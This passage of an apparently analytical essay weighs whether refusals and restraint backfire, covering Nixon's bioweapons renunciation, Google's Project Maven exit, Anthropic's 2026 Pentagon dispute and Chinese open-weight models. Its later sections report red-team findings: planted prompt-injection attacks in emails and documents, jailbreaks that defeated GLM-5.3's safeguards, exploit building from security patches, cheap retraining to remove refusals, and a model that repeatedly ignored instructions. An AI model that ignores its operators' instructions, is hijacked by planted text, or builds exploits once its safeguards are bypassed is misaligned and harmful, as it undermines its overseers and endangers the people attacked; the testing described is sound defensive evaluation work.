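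If the false story did lead the Soviet Union to produce more anthrax, it would be the best available link between the United States and the deaths in Sverdlovsk. But Soviet officials would have increased production because they thought the Americans were still competing, so the harm would have come from American agencies hiding their country's restraint, not from the restraint itself.

The CIA gave Soviet officials another reason for suspicion. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the agency had kept a small store of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in breach of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. They came too late to explain a decision made in 1971, but they would have helped anyone in Moscow who later argued against closing the programme.

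The backfire test depends on how much of the Soviet effort was a response to the American withdrawal, which cannot be determined from the programme's size or its growth after 1971. If Soviet leaders ended up with 45 facilities and would have built 45 anyway, the substitution share is zero, and the American decision removed the risks of the American programme without enlarging the Soviet one. If they would otherwise have built only 40, American restraint caused the other five. Because Soviet safety was so much worse, those five could have done more harm than everything the United States had shut down, so even a small effect would matter. The evidence does not rule out a small effect, but it makes a large one unlikely, because nearly all the causes Zilinskas can identify would have existed even if Nixon had done nothing.

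### What ground the United States lost

The United States lost little deterrent power by renouncing biological weapons, because it kept its nuclear weapons and its officials had concluded that responding to a biological attack in kind would not be useful.

The United States may have lost some knowledge. Zilinskas writes that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack with the livestock and crop diseases that the Soviet programme could have used in a long war, and the United States might have thought harder about such attacks if its own scientists had still been working on biological weapons. But American scientists had already tried to breed strains that resisted antibiotics and evaded vaccines, and Leitenberg notes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969. Nixon's order allowed Americans to keep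 studying such threats for defensive purposes. Ideas had mostly passed from the United States to the Soviet Union. American officials published technical details of their biological munitions in 1962 and again in 1972, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design.

American intelligence on the Soviet programme was poor both before and after the renunciation. The 2012 history describes it as thin before 1972 and "meager and often of dubious value" through the rest of the decade. The renunciation did not cause this, though it may have made officials less anxious to improve the intelligence. American officials got a clear view of the programme only in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close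 the programme, without success.

Nixon also gave up a bargaining chip, but it is doubtful that Brezhnev would have accepted inspections in 1971 in exchange for weapons the Americans did not want. Britain's draft treaty had provided for on-site inspections, which would have made Biopreparat much harder to hide, but American and Soviet negotiators took them out. The United States might have held out for them if it had still had its own programme to trade. Yet even after the Soviet Union had dissolved and its programme had been exposed, Russia kept its military laboratories closed. It agreed in September 1992 to open them to American and British visitors, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996.

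## Companies that refuse military AI work: Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

Nobody outside Russia can tell how much of the Soviet programme was a response to Nixon. It is much easier to see one supplier replace another when a company refuses work for its own government, because the customer stays the same. In 2018 Google withdrew from an AI project for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In 2026 the department expelled Anthropic for insisting on limits. Other companies took over nearly all the work both times. It is harder to establish whether they did it less carefully, and the answer depends largely on what the contracts allowed.

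### Google and Project Maven

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven's software was supposed to mark vehicles, buildings and people for an analyst to check. Google joined that September as a subcontractor. Most of its employees knew nothing about the work until early 2018, and the technology site Gizmodo made it public that March.

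Google called the project non-offensive because the software only flagged images for a person to look at. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel it and promise never to build technology for war. They argued that Google could not hand its moral responsibility to third parties, and that the project was no less risky for Google because Microsoft and Amazon were also involved. About a dozen people resigned. Work replied that the protesters were ignoring the lives such software might save, and criticised Google for running an AI research centre in Beijing while refusing to help its own country's military.

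On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. The following week Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, published AI principles that ruled out weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. Pichai said Google would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

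Maven continued without Google. ECS Federal, the contractor that had hired Google, stayed on the project, and a smaller firm, Clarifai, was already working on image recognition for it. By early 2019 Anduril, a young defence company, had Maven work, and Microsoft and Amazon also received contracts. In December 2019 Business Insider reported that Palantir, a data-analysis company, had taken over Google's former role. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines drone video with many other kinds of intelligence, later won an Army contract worth up to $480 million. In 2024 an American official told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

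The substitution share was therefore close to 1. The delay is harder to measure but was probably a few months at most. Google gave nine months' notice and kept working until its contract ended, so the department had time to arrange a replacement.

The difference in care between Google and its successors on Maven looks small. Google's principles were stricter on paper than its successors' policies. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in October 2018 that his company would keep selling technology to the military and raise ethical concerns as a supplier. But Google signed the Maven contract before it adopted these principles, and their ban on technology mainly meant to injure people might not have covered software that labelled video for an analyst. The Defense Department's rules on weapons and human judgement applied regardless of who wrote the code. Google's engineers might have tested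 the software more thoroughly than Palantir's did, but no public record compares their error rates. If the risk was about the same whichever company did the work, Google's withdrawal did not make Maven safer or more dangerous.

Google's restraint lasted less than seven years. By the end of 2022 it was one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. On 4 February 2025 it deleted its list of AI uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that would, among other things, support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international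 law and human rights but does not rule out any particular use.

Hassabis and Manyika were worried about other countries, but Google's withdrawal from Maven had passed the work to other American firms. Their reason therefore would not have supported a claim that leaving had backfired, and they did not make one. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform meant for more than three million military staff and contractors. Anthropic's Claude was supposed to follow, but the company and the Pentagon fell out over the terms.

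### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, while discussing GenAI.mil with Anthropic, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two.

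Amodei gave his reasons publicly on 26 February 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He objected to surveillance on principle. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI can assemble these into a picture of anyone's life, on a scale the law never anticipated. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because he thought current models were not reliable enough to run them, though he accepted that weapons which choose and attack targets with no person involved might one day be essential to American defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

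Two days earlier Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had met Amodei. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

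Anthropic did not agree. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products but gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence.

Anthropic refused only a small part of the work, the two uses in dispute, but in practice it lost all of it. It had wanted to keep supplying everything else, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

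### Who replaced it, and how quickly

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the same day. Moving the work off Claude took much longer, because other contractors had built it into their own products. One of these was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google had left. In early March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. In June, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (*Tech Times*, 2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI on its classified systems. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August.

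The US Defense Department missed its target of removing Claude by the end of August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's products and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on the BBC's. Later that month Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

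For the ordinary work, the substitution share was close to 1 and the delay was about seven months, but the military had hardly any gap in service because Anthropic kept supplying Claude during the changeover. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered it at nominal cost for as long as the move took, so that troops would not lose their tools in the middle of a war. Civilian agencies had no similar transition period, and several cut off access within days.

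Michael also said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had an interest in saying so, but even a modest loss of quality would not show that the department did less with AI. One official told Vincent that Claude, used at home on a paid account, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which cannot yet run agents or read email, and did not compare the models.

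No public evidence shows that anyone has taken up the refused work on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the share taken up could be zero. OpenAI reported that the department regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. Amodei said that, as far as he knew, the two exceptions had never held up the military's use of Claude. The dispute was over permission for uses that neither side said were imminent.

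### Comparing the written limits

OpenAI published its main contract terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and amended them on 2 March.

| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's contract, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies; no use by military intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement |
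| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Other decisions | No limit it insisted on | No high-stakes decisions where the same rules require a person's approval |
| Enforcement | Contract only; Anthropic could not see or block any use | Cloud service only, with OpenAI's own safety filters and security-cleared staff; OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it |

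Anthropic's limit on weapons was stricter than OpenAI's. OpenAI's clause forbids only what other rules already forbid, and the department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a review by senior officials but doesn't ban the weapons. OpenAI argues that its contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed. The published text cites the directive by date, but a later, looser policy might still change what "requires human control" means.

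OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on surveillance. OpenAI's March amendment covers purchased data, which was Amodei's main example, but it prohibits only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. Anthropic had told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and OpenAI's wording would not prevent that.

OpenAI was better placed to enforce its limits. Anthropic depended entirely on the department to keep its word. The military version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic couldn't read them, and it couldn't change or shut down a model once the department had it. OpenAI keeps control of its model, which runs in the cloud, and can update the filters, so it has some chance of noticing a breach. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon, which the contract doesn't provide. That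 is a real obstacle, though a weapon with a good data link could still take instructions from a model in a distant data centre.

A strict rule that nobody can check may well be less effective than a looser one that can be checked, so OpenAI wasn't obviously the less careful supplier. Grok is harder to judge. In January Hegseth had ordered that every contract for AI services include the phrase "any lawful use", so xAI presumably accepted at least that. If it negotiated nothing further, Grok has fewer limits on the two disputed uses than ChatGPT does.

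The backfire test is also hard to apply here, because the department had offered to keep Anthropic only if it dropped the limits that made it more careful. If Anthropic had agreed on 27 February, it would have sold Claude for all lawful uses without seeing how the department used it. Its risk ratio compared with OpenAI could then have been above 1, in which case the refusal did not backfire.

Anthropic might have had a better offer, since on 4 March, after the label, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreed language. The expulsion also applied to all the ordinary work, where small differences between models add up. If, to use invented figures, this work led to 100 serious mistakes a year with Claude and 103 with its replacements, the expulsion would cause three more a year, and the refusal would have to prevent at least three elsewhere to make up for them. There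 is no evidence for a gap in either direction. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and nobody has shown that it was safer.

### Who decides what is lawful

The department argues that Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington appeal, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar argument in 2019, when employees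 objected to a contract for Army headsets. He said Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that citizens had elected to protect their freedom.

Thayer's worry about embedded suppliers is the strongest part of this argument. The department had come to depend on Claude, and Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic. He also claimed that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. If officers did have to call the company during an operation, that would be much like giving it a veto.

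Amodei replied that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said the two limits covered broad kinds of use, and that the department was free to choose another contractor. The court record mostly supports him. The limits had been in Anthropic's terms from the start, including when the department gave the company a top-secret clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond those limits.

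The charge that a company's refusal amounts to a veto also gets weaker as other suppliers take over more of the refused work. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other suppliers, and within eight months he had replaced it. A company that the department can replace doesn't control what the department does, but it doesn't prevent much either. Anthropic could reasonably claim to be keeping its own product out of uses it thought wrong, but not to be protecting Americans from those uses, unless its refusal also changed what other companies or Congress did.

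### In the courts

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government relied on two procurement laws, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. In California, Judge Rita Lin (2026) suspended the measures on 26 March but noted that the department could still use other providers. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She also found that the officials' entire case rested on a four-page memorandum.

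The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the label, weighing one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled for the department by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This reasoning has some force, because a company that trains a model can shape what it will refuse, and a buyer might miss that in testing. But it would apply to any supplier with strong views, including OpenAI, which published three limits of its own.

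On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted it would probably agree. In the meantime, the label stands and Claude is out of the department's systems.

### What the refusals changed elsewhere

The Google employees mainly won public attention. Before 2018 few people outside the Pentagon had heard of Maven, and the protest pushed Google to write down what it would not build. The Pentagon adopted its own ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the dispute probably made them seem more urgent. But refusal did not spread among the large companies. Microsoft kept the headset contract its employees protested against, and Google became one of the suppliers available to the Pentagon when Anthropic refused.

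The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic's refusal from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The refusal may also have improved a rival's contract. OpenAI announced its terms on 28 February and two days later added the language on purchased data, which closed a gap Amodei had described that same week. OpenAI did not credit Anthropic, but it answered Anthropic's objections point by point and asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms. This is the sort of side effect Glover had in mind, and it could matter more than the refusal, because OpenAI's terms now govern some of the work Claude used to do.

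But Anthropic told the court that the punishment could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In asking for a rehearing, it argued that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If that is right, the next company will find it harder to refuse, and at least one supplier will be more likely to accept any given request. New suppliers were also eager for the work. By April generals were calling small defence AI companies that had previously struggled for attention, as Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*.

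From the outside, few people appear to have changed jobs over either dispute. Google lost about a dozen employees out of tens of thousands. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon. Resignations like these could make the remaining staff more willing to accept military work, since the people most likely to object are the ones who leave, but there were too few departures to have had much effect.

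Anthropic lost a place in the discussions about how the military uses AI. The Defense Department planned a working group of AI companies and officials on privacy and national security, which OpenAI said it would join, and Anthropic's proposed research on the reliability of autonomous weapons did not go ahead. Anthropic still worked with parts of the government. In April it gave officials access to Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using it. Anthropic's earlier position had given it little insight into military use, though, because its engineers answered the department's questions and requests but never saw what soldiers and analysts were asking Claude to do.

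## American models kept closed and Chinese models released openly

OpenAI could enforce some of its limits on the Pentagon because its model stayed on a cloud service it controlled. A developer loses that control when it publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make the model work. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. The leading American developers keep the weights of their strongest models private, while most leading Chinese developers publish theirs. The Chinese open-weight models have spread widely, including in the United States.

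In Congress, this difference has become part of the argument about losing ground to China. The House Select Committee on China has warned against making American companies choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and Chinese ones they can download. The phrase combines complaints about price and about restrictions. Restricting a model because it could help criminals is a form of restraint, but charging a high price for it is not.

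### Why developers keep or publish their weights

For years, American developers have had both competitive and safety reasons for keeping their models closed. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it was withholding details of the model because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

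How companies treat their old models is a fair test of whether they keep models closed for safety. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a free model, Meta's Llama 3.1, caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024. Releasing GPT-3.5 Turbo after that would have given criminals nothing they could not already download, but OpenAI kept it closed, which commercial secrecy can explain and safety cannot.

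Meta's motives are harder to separate. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta could publish its models without hurting its business, which did not depend on selling access to them. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Muse Spark, the model Meta introduced in April 2026, was available only through the company's own service. By then Meta was spending far more on AI and had more to lose by giving the results away, so both its safety concerns and its commercial interests favored keeping the model closed.

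The clearest case of restraint is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to selected defenders in April 2026. It was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted to give defenders a head start. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. To do this, Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model, though it could have sold access to the public while keeping the weights private.

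Chinese developers release models openly mostly for commercial and political reasons. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy protects a company only briefly, while publishing earns it respect and attracts talent. In a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee report that China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees say state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses, and that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

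Chinese companies also keep some models closed. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has sold Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service, according to data from the research group Epoch AI. A company that is behind has little to lose by giving its model away and may win users. Once people are willing to pay for its models, it has more reason to keep them closed, much like OpenAI.

### Downloads and American customers

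Chinese developers overtook American ones in downloads of open-weight models during 2025. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American companies for just under 16%, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025). Individuals and community groups made up much of the rest. Chinese models had a larger lead among people who adapt existing models for their own purposes. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt et al., 2025) reports that 63% of the new adapted models on the site in September 2025 were based on a Chinese model.

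Downloads are a rough measure, since one company may download a model hundreds of times while another downloads it once and serves millions of customers. The House investigation better shows how American firms use these models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). They handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs on each of 25 families of Chinese models it had deployed. It estimated that replacing one, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Anysphere reportedly built Composer 2, a model for its programming tool Cursor, on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

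Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing. Airbnb's chief executive said the company used Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", which the House Homeland Security Committee quoted in a letter to him. The committees conclude that cost, customisation and good performance drive adoption, and that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance. Some of these customers might have stayed with American suppliers if closed models had been cheaper, so their departure is better evidence of the effect of American prices than of American caution.

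The uses these firms lost to Chinese models were also fairly safe. The backfire test depends on the harm each use does, and a model that summarises complaints about a holiday flat does little harm, even if it would help a criminal who asked. Running it on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of customer data reaching China, as the committees acknowledge.

Programming is a more worrying use, because a flaw in the code can go unnoticed. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the request mentioned nothing political, and 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not show that the increase was intentional, and it may be a side effect of training the model to avoid sensitive subjects. A company testing the model only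 on ordinary requests would not have found the increase.

### What a user loses by switching

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese model has trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones.

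Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and counted the days from when a closed model first reached a given score to when a developer published the weights of a model that matched it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and Moonshot had not released a better model. Published lags disagree partly because some are measured on release day, when the gap is smallest, and others are averaged over months.

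All these figures are raw leads, meaning how far behind a follower is while both sides keep advancing. They don't measure how long a Chinese developer would need to catch up if the Americans stopped. They probably understate the American lead, since American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

*How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private tests. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the gap a user would notice on unfamiliar work.

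CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the same pattern. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for the US government. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is a Beijing company that published GLM-5.2's weights in June 2026. The table compares GLM-5.2's percentage scores with those of two American models then on general sale and of Mythos Preview.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
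|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| School mathematics competition | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| Building exploits for a web browser | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |

A user would lose nothing on exam questions by choosing GLM-5.2. The largest gaps are in long programming jobs. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private rewriting test.

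So a firm's loss depends mainly on how long and difficult its work is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that both open and closed models can do tasks that take a person under eight hours, but only closed models can do tasks that take eight to twelve. Mozilla has campaigned for open software since its founding, but its estimate of the lag, 4.4 months, is close to Epoch's. An open model can easily write Airbnb's summaries, but a company that wants an agent to rebuild its accounting system would still do better to pay an American supplier.

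The open models are also behind in cyberattacks, but the gap has narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months and found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

### How careful each side is

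CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 give a mixed picture of how careful Z.ai is. CAISI sent the model 30 requests for help with hacking that openly stated a malicious purpose. It refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its rules. But it attempted all ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

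CAISI also planted hostile instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents GLM-5.2 was handling, to see whether an outsider could take control of it. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI used software that searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

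The differences were larger with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude with its protections switched on. Anthropic was testing a competitor, so its results call for some caution, but other testers have also found reasons to worry. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before the updates reach users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build exploits for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks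 and, in separate tests, repeatedly ignored instructions.

Much of this difference comes from publishing the weights, whichever country the developer is in. American companies protect their models partly with separate filters that check requests and answers on the company's own servers. A downloaded model comes without these filters, and anyone can retrain it until it stops refusing. The House committees put the cost of retraining at a few thousand dollars in computing. American open-weight models have the same weakness, so comparing closed Claude with open GLM-5.3 overstates how much less careful Chinese companies are than American ones. The comparison is still the right one for judging what happens when criminals can download a model instead of having to get past a supplier's safeguards.

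In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committees cite.

The companies' broader safety practices divide less clearly by country. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts grade eight developers for its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+ and Google DeepMind got C. The American companies xAI and Meta got D, as did the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek, with Z.ai slightly ahead of Meta. Alibaba, also Chinese, got D−. The panel relied heavily on published documents and the companies' answers to a survey, so the grades partly reflect how much each company disclosed. Even so, the gap between Anthropic and Meta was much wider than the gap between Meta and Z.ai.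 Whether a Chinese company would be a less careful replacement therefore depends on which American company it replaces.

Chinese law also requires a company to pass a government security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. American federal law had no such requirement when the panel graded the companies. Much of the assessment concerns political content, and the effect is visible in CAISI's finding that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. This shows that Chinese developers can train a model to refuse reliably when the state requires it, but this censorship doesn't make the model any safer in the hands of a hacker abroad.

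### Moonshot's change to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot went further than most developers by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the one it published was still far better at hacking.

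Filtering dangerous text out of training data is promising for open-weight models because it doesn't depend on refusals. A user can quickly train a model out of refusing, but can't make it reveal information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text relevant to biological weapons from the data used to train small models. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, much longer than models with ordinary safeguards. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which limits the protection if the model can search the web.

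Filtering probably works less well against hacking than against biological weapons, which are a fairly narrow subject. Someone who understands how programs work already knows much of what is needed to break them, and removing manuals on attacks leaves that understanding in place. This would explain why Moonshot's score fell by less than ten points. OpenAI had filtered chemical, biological and nuclear material from the training data of its own open-weight models in 2025. Moonshot therefore matched an American safety practice and applied it to a harder subject, which somewhat lowered its model's test scores.

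### The American answer

OpenAI resumed publishing model weights in August 2025 with two gpt-oss models. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger one dangerous by retraining it on biology and hacking. They reported that even then it was less capable in those fields than OpenAI's closed model o3, and that it added little to what people could already do with other open models.

gpt-oss was popular. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss, and 10% as many as DeepSeek-R1. That means gpt-oss had more than twice as many as R1, the model that had made Chinese AI famous. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than gpt-oss on Epoch's index, but it was much larger, and few people could run it on their own machines.

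There is little sign, however, that gpt-oss displaced Chinese models. In the month after its release, 63% of new adapted models were built on Chinese ones, and Airbnb's chief executive praised Qwen a month later. In July 2025, before gpt-oss came out, Alibaba had released a Qwen model that scored higher than it on Epoch's index, though the margins of error overlapped. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds and studies open models, includes only Chinese models in its timeline of key releases for 2026, three from Z.ai and one from Moonshot. A single American model, even a popular one, could not keep customers while Chinese companies offered better ones every few months.

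Amazon made the next attempt with Ergo, publishing its weights on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests. Raschka estimates that Ergo is about three months behind Kimi and six behind the best closed models. Ergo has been out for only a few days, so it is too early to know whether firms like DoorDash will switch to it.

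US companies may not have a free choice of models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Under such a rule, an American model could displace Chinese ones without being better, because affected firms would need only an adequate replacement. Without the rule, a company that has spent months adapting Qwen has little reason to move to a model that performs worse.

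A hacker needs only one capable model, and GLM-5.3 will stay available for download however many companies choose Ergo. An American release can therefore only add to the models attackers can use. It adds very little if the new model is no better at hacking than the free ones, which is roughly what OpenAI tried to show for gpt-oss. A model that won customers by being much better than the Chinese ones could also help attackers do more, unless its developer had limited its hacking ability.

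Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview therefore looks sound, even though a Chinese company later released a similar model. If Anthropic had released the weights in April 2026, criminals could have used them immediately. Instead they got GLM-5.3 in August, and in the meantime defenders were using the better model to find flaws. The committees' case for American open models is strongest for businesses that want cheap software, and those businesses don't need a model that can break into a bank.

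## The 2013 race model and experiments on racing

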